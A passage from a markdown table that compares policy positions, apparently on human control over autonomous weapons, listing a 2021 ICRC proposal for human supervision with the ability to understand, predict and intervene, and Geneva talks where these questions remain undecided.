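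| ICRC proposal (2021) | Yes, as a supervisor | Enough to understand and predict the effects | Enough to intervene |
| Geneva talks (no final text yet) | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
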